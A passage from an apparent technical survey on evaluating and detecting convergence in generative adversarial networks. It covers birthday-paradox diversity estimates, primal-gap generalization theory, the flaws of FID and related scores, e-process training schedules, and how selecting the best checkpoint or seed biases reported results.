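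| Stacked GAN, cats or trucks | 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 per class |
| Stacked GAN, cars or frogs | 50 | 2,500 | 5,000 per class |

ALI trains a generator together with an encoder that maps images back to noise. Stacked GAN had the best Inception Score on CIFAR-10 at the time, yet it seems to have produced fewer distinct cars than its training set contained. The duplicates these GANs generated looked quite different from the nearest training images, so the GANs weren't just copying them.

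The estimates are rough. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Padala and Gujar, 2018) gives the lower estimate for faces as 640,000 instead of 160,000, based on a later version of the study. People also have to decide what counts as a duplicate, which is difficult with blurry or noisy samples.

The count can be much too low when the generator produces some images more often than others. If one image has a 10% chance of appearing, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate 61% of the time, even if the generator spreads the other 90% over billions of images. Producing one image that often is also a serious flaw, but a different one from having only a few hundred images.

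Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. The estimated number of distinct images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off. This fits the theorem, though they describe the experiment as a crude first test.

Little is known about later models. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) uses a face recognition network instead of human judges to estimate that its model can generate 60,000 distinct faces, three times the size of its training set. Odena thinks there is good evidence that GANs produce low variety, and suggests using them for tasks where low variety does little harm, such as editing images.

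No one seems to have published birthday-paradox estimates of how many distinct images BigGAN, StyleGAN2 or R3GAN can produce. R3GAN covers all 1,000 modes of StackedMNIST, but a generator could do that with only 1,000 distinct images, so this doesn't show that it learned the distribution. Its recall of 0.57 on CIFAR-10 suggests that it still misses much of the variety in the real data.

### Whether better discriminators would help

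Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, argue that the discriminator only has to detect the bad generators that the generator's architecture allows, not every possible one. For example, a generator that can produce only Gaussians with some minimum spread can't memorize a finite list of images.

They look for discriminators whose divergence is small only when the Wasserstein distance W is small too. For Gaussians, networks with a single layer are enough. For generators that are invertible networks, they design a discriminator with one more layer than the generator and prove that, up to constants and factors that depend on the network,

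W² ≤ d ≤ W.

A small d then rules out mode collapse, even if the data have exponentially many modes. The number of training examples needed grows only polynomially.

Low variety in a GAN's samples may come from training that fails to minimize the divergence. Bai and colleagues suspect this happens often, since a well-trained discriminator can often still tell them from real data. If they are right, training a strong new discriminator, as the minimax loss requires, should reveal the missing modes. Their experiments support this only on synthetic data, where the divergence measured on new samples tracked the true distance. Their main theory also assumes that some allowed generator matches the data, which may not hold for photographs.

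An encoder doesn't provide a similar guarantee, even though ALI had the highest count for faces. In *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, Arora, Risteski and Zhang combined the birthday test with a proof that the objective of GANs with encoders can't prevent mode collapse. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) describes the construction. The objective can be close to its optimum even when the encoder copies out noise already present in some of the image's pixels and the generator uses its noise input to choose from a limited list of memorized images.

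More recent theory also restricts the networks or the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that guarantees from finite samples are meaningful only for a limited discriminator class. *Learning Brenier Potentials with Convex Generative Adversarial Neural Networks* (2025) limits the generator to gradients of strongly convex functions. With suitable networks, the JSD between the generated and data distributions can get arbitrarily close to the training error that remains as the data grow. This result takes the training error as given, so it doesn't show that training succeeds.

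*Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) extends the theory to data from certain dynamical systems, where successive examples aren't independent. With n examples, the generalization errors shrink like n^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, so four times as much data roughly halves them.

### Training data and new data

A small gap on the training data need not stay small on new data. Arora and colleagues say that a GAN generalizes if the distance between a real sample and a generated sample is close to the distance between the distributions they come from. They show that the JSD and the Wasserstein distance fail this test for high-dimensional Gaussians, unless the samples are exponentially large. The failure can go either way:

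- A perfect generator looks bad. Two samples from the same distribution have a JSD of log 2 and a Wasserstein distance above 1, although both true values are 0.
- A generator that copies the training set looks perfect. Its distance from the training set is 0, but its JSD from the true distribution is log 2.

The neural net divergence carries over to new data once n exceeds the bound above, because none of the discriminators it uses can distinguish a sample of that size from the full distribution. For the same reason, it can't detect low variety in the generator's output.

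In practice, discriminators can memorize their training data. The forum discussion *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* is about why some discriminators do no better than chance on ImageNet validation images.

Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, asked which quantity one should compare between training data and new data. One candidate is the minimax loss, which they call the primal risk. Let R(θ) be the minimax loss of generator θ on the whole data distribution, and R_S(θ) its minimax loss on a training set S. If training on S produces the generator θ_S, the generalization error is

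the average of R(θ_S) − R_S(θ_S) over training sets.

With an ordinary loss and no opponent, a model that reaches the lowest training loss and has a small generalization error must be close to the best possible. This is because training can fit chance patterns in the sample, so the lowest training loss is, on average, no higher than the lowest true loss. In a GAN, the discriminator can fit chance patterns too, which raises the lowest training loss, so this argument no longer holds.

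Their counterexample has one parameter per player and a single number z for each data point. The objective is

½θ² − (ψ²/(2n²) − zψ + 1)θ,

with θ between 0 and 1 and a wide range for ψ. The values of z average 0 over the whole distribution and have a standard deviation of about 1/√n.

Over the whole distribution, z averages to 0 and drops out of the loss. The discriminator's best ψ is then 0, and the remaining loss, R(θ) = ½θ² − θ, is lowest at θ = 1. In a training set, the average of z is rarely exactly 0, and the discriminator can use the difference. If the average is 1/n, which is a typical size, the discriminator's best response is ψ = n and the minimax loss becomes R_S(θ) = ½θ² − ½θ. Training therefore stops at θ = ½.

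| | Training set | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss at θ = ½ | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Lowest possible minimax loss | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.125 |

The generator is 0.125 worse than the best one, although it seems to generalize very well because its minimax loss is lower on the whole distribution than on the training set. Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that the average shortfall is at least 0.02, and for large n it is about 0.14.

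They propose the difference in the last row, which they call the primal gap:

Δ(θ) = R(θ) − the lowest value of R

Δ_S(θ) = R_S(θ) − the lowest value of R_S.

The generalization error of the primal gap is the average of Δ(θ_S) − Δ_S(θ_S). In the example, this difference is 0.125 for this training set, so it detects the problem that the plain minimax loss does not detect.

The example is artificial because the game changes with n so that more data never helps. The GAN example is closer to practice. Suppose the data have many dimensions, the training set isn't exponentially large, and the discriminator is strong enough to separate any two sets of images. The discriminator can then separate the training images from generated ones even if the generator is perfect. M is then 0 on the training set, the same value as in total failure, although its true value is −0.693.

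Ozdaglar and colleagues also prefer the primal gap to the duality gap, because the primal gap's minimum is 0 even if no Nash equilibrium exists. The primal gap equals the proximal gap at λ = 0, so the best generator in a poor class also scores 0 on it.

The primal gap provably generalizes well if replacing one training example barely changes the trained networks and the discriminator's best replies don't require large parameters. The main proof assumes that the objective is concave in the discriminator's parameters, which isn't true of neural networks. An extension instead assumes that the search for the best discriminator works reliably. Computing the primal gap requires the lowest possible R, which nobody knows for a real GAN, so the gap is more useful in theory than for monitoring a run.

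### Generators that copy the training set

A model that copies its training data can beat a trained GAN on standard scores. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) compared a GAN with a "model" that only outputs its training images. They also trained a new convolutional network to tell generated images from real ones and used its loss as a divergence.

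| Score | GAN | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Network divergence, training images | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| Network divergence, test images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Computing FID on test images isn't enough to fix it, because the training images have nearly the same feature mean and covariance as the test images. Only the network divergence on test images gives the GAN a better score than the training images.

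The birthday paradox explains part of this. Suppose a score needs only m generated samples to be accurate to within ε. A generator that has memorized m² good samples will rarely repeat one among m draws, so its score can differ from the full distribution's by at most 2ε. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the square root of 50,000 is about 224, so a score that is accurate with 224 generated images can't heavily penalize a generator for copying the whole dataset.

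The network divergence can detect a generator that copies its training images, because training the network can involve around ten million generated samples. Such a generator keeps producing the same images, so the network can memorize them and recognize them as generated.

This matters for the duality gap and the minimax loss. Grnarova and colleagues split the data three ways, which stopped the opposing discriminator from scoring well by memorizing real images. But to expose a generator that copies its training images, the discriminator has to memorize the generated images. The 150 search steps they used on CIFAR-10 are probably too few for that. A longer search with a larger discriminator would be more likely to succeed.

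This kind of score may favor GANs that trained against a similar discriminator, although Gulrajani and colleagues cite experiments in which divergences based on different GAN losses largely agreed. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that network divergences aren't robust to memorization either.

Scores designed for a particular field can have the same weakness. In *Learning Generative Models of Tissue Organization with Supervised GANs* (2020), a simple baseline looked perfect on measurements of cell shape even though its variety was largely limited by its dataset, so the researchers added a birthday test.

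### Learning without a falling divergence

A GAN can also make progress that a divergence doesn't show. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) tested Arjovsky and colleagues' example of two parallel lines, where gradient descent on the JSD makes no progress.

Fedus and colleagues put real data on a randomly placed line and let the generator produce points on another line. They trained the GAN with the non-saturating loss and five discriminator updates per generator update. The generator's line moved onto the data.

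This works because the discriminator is a smooth function learned from samples, so it usually has some slope between the lines, and the non-saturating loss amplifies even a weak slope. The fit got worse in higher dimensions and with 100 discriminator updates per step, and gradient penalties helped with both. Still, one success disproves the claim that such a GAN can't learn this task.

They conclude that a divergence can describe where training should end without describing how it gets there. Computing the exact JSD at every checkpoint would indicate total failure until the lines met.

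Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, reply that the non-saturating loss does approximately minimize a divergence, just not the JSD. With the best discriminator, the generator's updates follow the gradient of

KL(½p + ½q ‖ p),

apart from a constant factor. For the generator that makes flawless cats and no dogs, this is only 0.13. If a generator makes both but also makes birds 1% of the time, it is infinite, because the data contain no birds. The loss therefore punishes unrealistic samples far more than missing ones, which helps to explain why these GANs often produce good images with little variety.

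This doesn't explain the parallel lines, though, because the new divergence is also infinite until the lines meet. Shannon and colleagues assume the real and generated distributions overlap everywhere, and recommend adding noise to the generator's output so that they do.

The experiments by Fedus and colleagues don't show that GANs generally learn the whole distribution, either. In the line task, the generator had exactly the right form to match the data. On celebrity faces, their non-saturating GANs produced images that were less varied than the test set at most settings, even with gradient penalties.

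## Scores and statistical tests computed from generated samples

Most people who train GANs use a score computed from generated samples rather than estimating a duality gap or a divergence. They save checkpoints at regular intervals, compute the score for each one, and stop when it no longer improves. For example, *Deciding When to Switch* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored 50,000 generated images every 5,000 generator updates and reported the best score from each run.

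*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) reviews more than 24 quantitative scores for GANs and lists seven properties that a good score should have, such as favoring varied samples, agreeing with human judgment and having known bounds. None of the seven concerns whether training has converged. The scores are meant to measure quality, so using them to detect convergence goes beyond their intended purpose.

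### Computing FID

To compute FID, the most common score, researchers calculate the mean and covariance of the real images' Inception features once, usually on the training set. At each checkpoint, they generate tens of thousands of images, resize them to fit Inception's input, and record 2,048 features for each.

The score depends on the set of real images, the method for resizing the generated images, and the copy of Inception used. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reuses the reference images used for an earlier diffusion model to keep its scores comparable.

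FID also depends on the number of images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) computed FID between the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which should be close to 0. With 10,000 images, the estimate was about 8.1 and still falling as more images were used. For comparison, the FIDs of R3GAN and StyleGAN2-ADA on this dataset differ by only 0.46.

The bias arises because an estimated FID can't be negative, so random errors don't cancel. Suppose the generator is perfect and its features have covariance C. The average of n feature vectors differs from the true mean by a random vector with expected squared length Tr(C)/n, which is added to the score in full. Errors in the estimated covariance matrix add more. That matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) notes that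 estimating it reliably requires far more than 2,048 images.

Using the same number of images for every model helps, but it doesn't always prevent ranking errors. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2,048 features in which estimates from even 50,000 samples consistently ranked two models in the wrong order. Repeated estimates barely varied, so small error bars would have made the wrong ranking look reliable.

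### What the features measure

Inception learned its features by classifying ImageNet photographs, so they suit other kinds of images less well. An early sign of this came from the Inception Score, which uses the network's class predictions. Bińkowski and colleagues computed it for eight GANs trained on bedroom photographs. The highest score, 3.46, went to a GAN with a very poor FID of 122. Real bedroom photographs scored 2.36, lower than all eight GANs.

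FID avoids this failure by comparing the generated images with real ones, but it can still be misleading. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) splits the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. For images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with the everyday photographs in COCO, the FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. This direction runs from cluttered scenes to simple images of one subject. The third most important direction corresponded best to ImageNet's food classes, including Dungeness crab and mashed potato.

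When Lee and Kim raised the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, a separate score for image quality improved but FID got worse. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from the direction for simple compositions. The increase reflected a real change, because the images had moved further from COCO, which contains more cluttered scenes. But anyone using FID to judge the quality of individual images would have chosen too few steps.

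On ImageNet, FID also no longer measures how far the best generators fall short of real images. Yang and colleagues report that real validation images have an FID of 1.68 against the training images, while many recent generators score 1.5 or less. They trained one generator directly on FID and got 0.72, yet people can still easily tell generated images from real ones. As with the duality gap, a score is a weaker check on a generator that was trained on it.

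### Alternatives and current practice

The simplest alternative is to keep the formula and replace the network. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), Stein and colleagues found in 2023 that Inception features agree poorly with human judgments of modern generators, and recommended DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. The values then depend on the version of DINOv2. *GPIC* (2026) compared eight versions on five generators and found strong but imperfect agreement on how the generators rank (0.795, where 1 is full agreement).

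Yang and colleagues combine six feature networks. For each network, they divide the generated images' distance from the training set by the real validation images' distance from it. They then average the six ratios, so real validation images score 1. With Inception alone, the generator with an FID of 0.72 would score 0.43, apparently better than real images. The best model they trained scores 1.89 across all six networks.

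The kernel inception distance, or KID, drops FID's assumption that the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Bińkowski and colleagues define the similarity of two feature vectors x and y, each with d entries, as

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³.

KID is the average similarity between pairs of real images, plus the average between pairs of generated images, minus twice the average between a real and a generated image. The estimate is unbiased, so using few images makes it noisy but not systematically too high. A related score, CMMD, uses a different kernel and features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

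Precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how much of the range of real images they cover. To compute precision, each real image is given a ball in feature space that just reaches its kth nearest real neighbor. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball built the same way around the generated images.

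These scores can disagree. Suppose, for example, that half the real images show cats and half show dogs, and that each image has a single feature, which is very close to −1 for cats and 1 for dogs.

| Generator | FID | KID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only cats | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only dogs | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 | 0 | 0 | near 0 | near 1 |

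The last generator mostly produces images somewhere between a cat and a dog, yet its FID is perfect because the mean and variance match those of the real data. Precision detects the problem, but KID doesn't, because its cubic kernel compares the averages of the feature, its square and its cube, and all three match.

FID is still the standard in 2026. Lee and Kim call it the standard even as they criticize it, as do Yang and colleagues, and *AdvFD* (2026) lists Fréchet distances among the standard tools for evaluating image generation. The DINOv2 version probably comes second. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* reports it alongside FID, the Inception Score, precision and recall.

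### Why a plateau isn't convergence

Suppose a GAN keeps switching between generating only cats and only dogs, with an FID of 2 in both phases. Its FID, KID, precision and recall curves all stay flat even though its entire output keeps changing. A GAN that has permanently settled on cats gets exactly the same values.

Comparing the generator with its own earlier checkpoints can detect the switching. In the toy case, the Fréchet distance is 4 between a cat checkpoint and a dog checkpoint, and 0 between checkpoints of the settled GAN. This comparison measures whether the output has stopped changing, which FID against the data does not.

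Smoothing can hide a cycle too. In game A, where all the data sit at 0 and all the samples at θ, the Fréchet distance computed directly on the points is θ². As the parameters move around a circle of radius 0.5, this distance swings between 0 and 0.25 twice per turn, but a moving average over half a turn stays flat at 0.125.

In *CoQui*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN with a simulated quantum circuit on handwritten digits. They smoothed the FID curves over five evaluations and interpreted the leveling off as "stable convergence". They also plotted the raw curves behind the smoothed ones, which makes a large cycle harder to miss. The final FID was about 40 for all ten digits together and between 16 and 26 for GANs trained on a single digit. They point out that these values aren't comparable because each dataset has its own reference statistics. An FID of 40 therefore doesn't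 show how much better the ten-digit GAN could have become.

The score of held-out real images can serve as a target. Bińkowski and colleagues measured an FID of 2.49 for held-out bedroom images and 2.25 for held-out faces, while their best GANs scored 31.95 and 20.55. Computing this target requires thousands of held-out images, and a generator can beat it by copying the training set.

A score can also level off too early. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN on 70,000 hand-drawn apples and scored it with features from a network that classifies house numbers. The Fréchet distance stopped improving at iteration 1,300, but the drawings kept getting better. A classifier score based on the same network was highest for the untrained generator.

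### Testing with a new classifier

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. In the classifier version, one trains a new network to distinguish real from generated images and measures its accuracy on images it hasn't seen. If the distributions are identical, the expected accuracy is 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test images. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy above 52.6% is evidence of a difference at the usual 5% level.

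This test has a known value on any dataset when the generator succeeds, and it doesn't require a pretrained network. The best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. For the generator that makes only cats, TV is ½ and the best accuracy is 75%.

Odena objects that one small defect can dominate the result if it appears in every sample. If a generator were perfect except for a faint checkerboard texture, a good classifier would learn to spot the texture and reach nearly 100% accuracy. Its accuracy would be about the same if the generator also produced badly deformed objects, so removing the deformities would hardly change it. This is a serious flaw for a progress curve, because the accuracy could stay near 100% for almost the entire run.

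Odena suggests training a series of critics. The first would find the most obvious defect, the second would have to ignore that defect and find another, and so on, producing a ranked list of defects instead of one number. He sketches how to do this by gradually discarding the patterns that vary most in the critic's internal activations, but reports no experiment. Ideally, he would use human judges, and he suggests reducing the expense by predicting their answers and asking them only when the prediction is uncertain.

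### Lowering the learning rate when progress stops

Bińkowski and colleagues used KID to decide when to lower the learning rate during training. Every 2,000 generator steps, they tested whether images from the current generator were significantly closer to real validation images than images from the generator 20,000 steps earlier. If the test found no significant improvement three times in a row, they halved the learning rate. This meant they didn't have to choose a learning rate by hand for each GAN.

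The test needs no target value, because it measures progress rather than quality. But it can miss real progress. If the generator is improving so slowly that the test detects it only half the time, and the checks are independent, three checks in a row will miss it one time in eight. The rule would then slow down a run that was still improving. Using more images in each check would reduce this risk.

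The rule can also make a GAN stop changing, which people look for as a sign of convergence. If a GAN keeps switching between cats and dogs, its current images are never closer to the data than the older ones, so the checks would nearly always fail. The 150,000 generator steps that Bińkowski and colleagues used for photographs allow about 65 checks and 21 halvings of the learning rate, which would reduce it to less than a millionth of its initial value. The parameters would then barely move, but the generator would still make only one kind of animal.

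### Matches between checkpoints

Olsson and colleagues treat evaluation as a tournament. In each match, a saved discriminator judges a batch of real images and a batch from a saved generator, and every mistake counts as a win for the generator. Including real images prevents a discriminator from winning by calling everything fake. They then compute ratings with Glicko2, a chess rating system in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

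The first test used 20 checkpoints from one GAN trained on photographs of house numbers. The ratings rose during training, much like a score based on a classifier for that dataset. Without matches between checkpoints far apart in training, the generators' average win rate was no longer informative, but the ratings still were. Skipping matches saves computation, since a full tournament between 20 generators and 20 discriminators takes 400 matches. On the hand-drawn apples, the ratings kept rising after iteration 1,300, as the images visibly improved.

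A larger tournament included five GANs and one model of another type. The ratings mostly agreed with the Fréchet distance, except on one GAN, which ranked first by rating but behind two others by Fréchet distance. The researchers thought the ratings were right, but they were judging the samples informally.

The method has several weaknesses, most of which Olsson and colleagues acknowledge:

- The discriminators judge one image at a time, so a generator that repeats a single good image can win.
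- Ratings from different tournaments aren't comparable. Adding a new GAN to a tournament of N others can take up to 2N more matches.
- Discriminators can be poor judges of unfamiliar images. They gave fairly mild penalties to images that black rectangles covered completely.
- Discriminators stopped being useful once the generator was nearly perfect. On a simple Gaussian task, this happened from iteration 8,000. Discriminators that had trained against ten past generators continued to work.

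A flat rating, like a flat FID, can mean either that training has finished or that the GAN is cycling. In the GAN that alternates between cats and dogs, each generator fools the discriminators that have just learned to reject the other animal and loses to the rest, so all the generators would get similar ratings. But the full table of match results would show the cycling as alternating stripes of wins and losses.

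*Using Skill Rating as Fitness on the Evolution of GANs* (2020) uses the ratings during training. It keeps a population of generators and discriminators, matches them against each other, and selects networks for reproduction by their rating. This selection only requires ranking the current networks, so the lack of an absolute scale matters less.

### Evidence that stays valid under constant checking

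Ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for repeated checks. If nothing has changed and one runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Kim and colleagues avoid this with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis. Reinvesting the winnings at every check gives an e-process. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

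They use this to decide when to switch between training the discriminator and training the generator. While the discriminator trains, the null hypothesis is that the total variation distance between real and generated data is at most a. For one real and one generated image, the e-value is

E = 4rg / (1 + a)²,

where r is the probability of "real" that the discriminator gives the real image, and g is the probability of "generated" that it gives the generated one. This is valid because the averages of r and g add up to at most 1 + TV, and so to at most 1 + a under the hypothesis. The average of 4rg is then at most (1 + a)².

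Evidence accumulates quickly with a = 0.1, 64 pairs per check and the paper's betting rule, which risks half the total each time. If the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, the total roughly halves at every check. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 each time, the first check multiplies the total by about 167. With α = 0.1 the threshold is 10, so the discriminator stops training after that check.

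The generator then trains against the frozen discriminator while a test evaluates the reverse hypothesis, that this discriminator still separates the two distributions by at least a set amount. Once there is enough evidence against this hypothesis, the discriminator resumes training. Each phase lasts one to ten updates. The switch only changes which network trains next and doesn't end training or alter the learning rate.

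A switch also does not show that the distributions are close or far apart. The real images come from a finite training set, and the total variation distance between such a set and a generator with continuous output is always 1, so the first hypothesis, taken literally, is false from the start. Kim and colleagues also give a version in which the current discriminator measures the separation, but its result depends on that discriminator. They acknowledge that the generator's phase may end because the frozen discriminator has become outdated.

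On data with 16 clusters, the phase lengths changed as training progressed. Later in training, the discriminator typically used all ten updates without finding enough separation, while the generator often stopped after one. Kim and colleagues consider this consistent with convergence, and the samples covered all 16 clusters. But a discriminator that had learned nothing would produce the same pattern, because with the settings for this experiment, constant outputs of ½ would end the generator's phase after one update and never end the discriminator's phase early.

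The CIFAR-10 experiments compared the method with fixed schedules and with the separate learning rates of Heusel and colleagues. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs of 100,000 generator updates each. A schedule of 5:1 means five discriminator updates per generator update.

| Schedule | FID, classic loss | FID, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1:1 | 83.41 ± 6.44 | 80.30 ± 8.54 |
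| Fixed 5:1 | 17.54 ± 0.55 | 13.54 ± 0.32 |
| Separate learning rates | 35.00 ± 5.96 | 31.11 ± 5.63 |
| E-process | 15.88 ± 0.35 | 13.21 ± 0.36 |

The improvement with the classic loss looks real. Kim and colleagues chose their settings using the same five runs and the same scores, which favors their method, but all four settings they tried gave FIDs between 15.59 and 16.04. With the hinge loss, which stops rewarding the discriminator once its scores are clearly right, the advantage over 5:1 is 0.33, which is about one standard deviation and could easily be chance. The number of discriminator updates also differed between methods, so the comparison doesn't hold computation fixed.

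### Data without a trusted feature network

Fréchet distances for video, sound and proteins each use their own feature network, and it can be unclear what these networks respond to. The usual video version uses a network trained to recognize actions. Lee and Kim describe an earlier experiment in which researchers distorted real videos, either in the same way in every frame or differently in each one. Distorting each frame differently makes the video flicker, but the flicker barely raised the distance. For proteins, Lee and Kim found that one direction in feature space, associated with how regular the structures are, accounted for most of the distance. Earlier work had partly attributed the distance to a lack of beta sheets, a common structural element, but the direction related to beta sheets contributed little.

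The order of the values matters in a time series. The series 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, 0 contain the same values, so a distance that ignores order is 0. Dynamic time warping instead aligns the two series in order so that the total difference is as small as possible, and a value in either series can match several consecutive values in the other. With squared differences, the total for these two series is 20. It is 0 for the series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0, which have the same bump at different times.

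Podobiński and Chudziak used this distance to build a score for whole datasets, which they used to monitor their GAN for price data. For each series in a sample from one dataset, they find the distance to the nearest series in the other dataset and the distance to the nearest series in its own dataset. The score is the average absolute difference between these two distances. It should be near 0 when generated series are about as close to real ones as real series are to each other. If the search within a series' own dataset excludes the series itself, exact copies of real series raise the score, because their distance to the nearest real series is 0.

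FID would also be difficult to apply to their data, because each Bitcoin dataset had only about 340 to 370 overlapping series, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows. Podobiński and Chudziak wanted the generated data to improve forecasts, so they could test for that more directly. They trained one forecasting network on real prices and another on both real and generated prices, and the second was more accurate on prices that the GAN had never seen. This test measures what the user wants, but it requires training another network for every checkpoint tested.

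For physical simulations, researchers can monitor statistics that their field already trusts, such as the mass histogram, peak count and power spectrum of the cosmological maps. The error between two batches of real simulations gives a natural target for the error between generated and real ones, because it shows how small the error can get by chance. The errors for different statistics may level off at different times. If the histogram has stopped improving but the power spectrum hasn't, the generator is still learning.

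## What a convergence measure would change in model selection and reproducibility

Researchers often train a GAN with several random seeds and hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate), score each run at regular intervals, and report the best checkpoint's score. Brock and colleagues did something similar when they reported BigGAN's scores from before its collapse. Kim and colleagues took the highest Inception Score and the lowest FID from each run's 20 checkpoints, so the two scores may come from different checkpoints.

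If nobody can tell when training has finished, keeping the checkpoint with the best score is a sensible way to choose a network. It is a worse way to compare training methods, because the best score also depends on how many checkpoints were scored for each method.

### The advantage of more checkpoints

Suppose a GAN's true FID is 10 at every checkpoint, and each measured score includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest measured score is then below 10 on average.

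| Checkpoints scored | Average best FID |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 9.54 |
| 20 | 9.44 |
| 40 | 9.35 |

Two identical GANs would differ by 0.19 if one team scored 10 checkpoints and the other scored 40.

Larger fluctuations also lower the best score. With 20 checkpoints and a standard deviation of 0.6, the best FID drops to 8.88 on average, although the mean FID is still 10. Reporting the best checkpoint therefore favors GANs that haven't settled.

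If the fluctuations are measurement noise, scoring the chosen checkpoint again on newly generated images removes the advantage. But Lucic, Kurach and colleagues found little such noise in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018). They compared 50 random samples of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the 10,000 test images, and the FID had a standard deviation of only 0.02. Swings of 0.3 between checkpoints would therefore mostly come from real changes in the generator. In that case the chosen network is better than the average one and a user should keep it, but the comparison still favors whoever scored more checkpoints. The table probably overstates this effect, since checkpoints close together in training tend to have similar scores.

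### Seven GANs with the same tuning budget

Differences across seeds and hyperparameter settings can be much larger. Lucic and colleagues trained seven kinds of GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model with no discriminator, on four datasets. They gave the GANs nearly the same architecture and tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each model on each dataset. Every five epochs, they computed FID from 10,000 generated and 10,000 test images, and they kept the best score of each run. They then trained each model 50 more times with its best settings and different seeds.

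The table gives the mean FID and standard deviation over those seeds. The averages leave out outliers, which were usually severe mode collapses or failed runs.

| Model | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minimax GAN | 65.6 ± 4.2 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 9.8 ± 0.9 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 6.8 ± 0.5 |
| Least-squares GAN | 53.9 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 7.8 ± 0.6 |
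| WGAN, clipped weights | 41.3 ± 2.0 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 6.7 ± 0.4 |
| WGAN-GP | 30.0 ± 1.0 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 20.3 ± 5.0 |
| DRAGAN | 42.3 ± 3.0 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 0.4 |
| BEGAN | 38.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| VAE | 85.7 ± 3.8 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 23.8 ± 0.6 |

No model scores best on every dataset. WGAN-GP has by far the best score on faces but the worst of any GAN on MNIST. Lucic and colleagues conclude that none of the GANs consistently outperforms the non-saturating GAN from 2014. Their table doesn't fully support this, because the WGAN with clipped weights has a lower average FID on all four datasets, although the difference on MNIST is negligible. But the non-saturating GAN's hyperparameter ranges carried over better than the WGAN's in a second search, where the researchers tried only 50 settings per model and used ranges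 chosen on Fashion-MNIST for the other datasets.

The evidence about tuning budgets is stronger. Lucic and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the 100 runs and recorded the best FID in each. With small budgets, the results overlapped too much for a statistically significant comparison, and a weaker model with a large budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. They suggest that improvements can come from computation and tuning more than from new algorithms. Their results show that unequal tuning can produce differences that look like progress, but we cannot tell from the study how much of the claimed progress came from tuning, because they did not reconstruct the budgets behind earlier papers.

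Choosing the best seed can have a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, the non-saturating GAN averages 58.5 and the clipped WGAN 55.2. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten non-saturating runs averages 55.6. A paper that compared that best run with one typical WGAN run would find almost no difference.

Lucic and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of the best FID for a fixed compute budget instead of a single best score. Their experiments took about 6.85 years of GPU time, so few teams could do the same. The experiments also used small images and essentially one architecture, and don't rule out larger differences between the models under other conditions.

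### What later benchmarks changed

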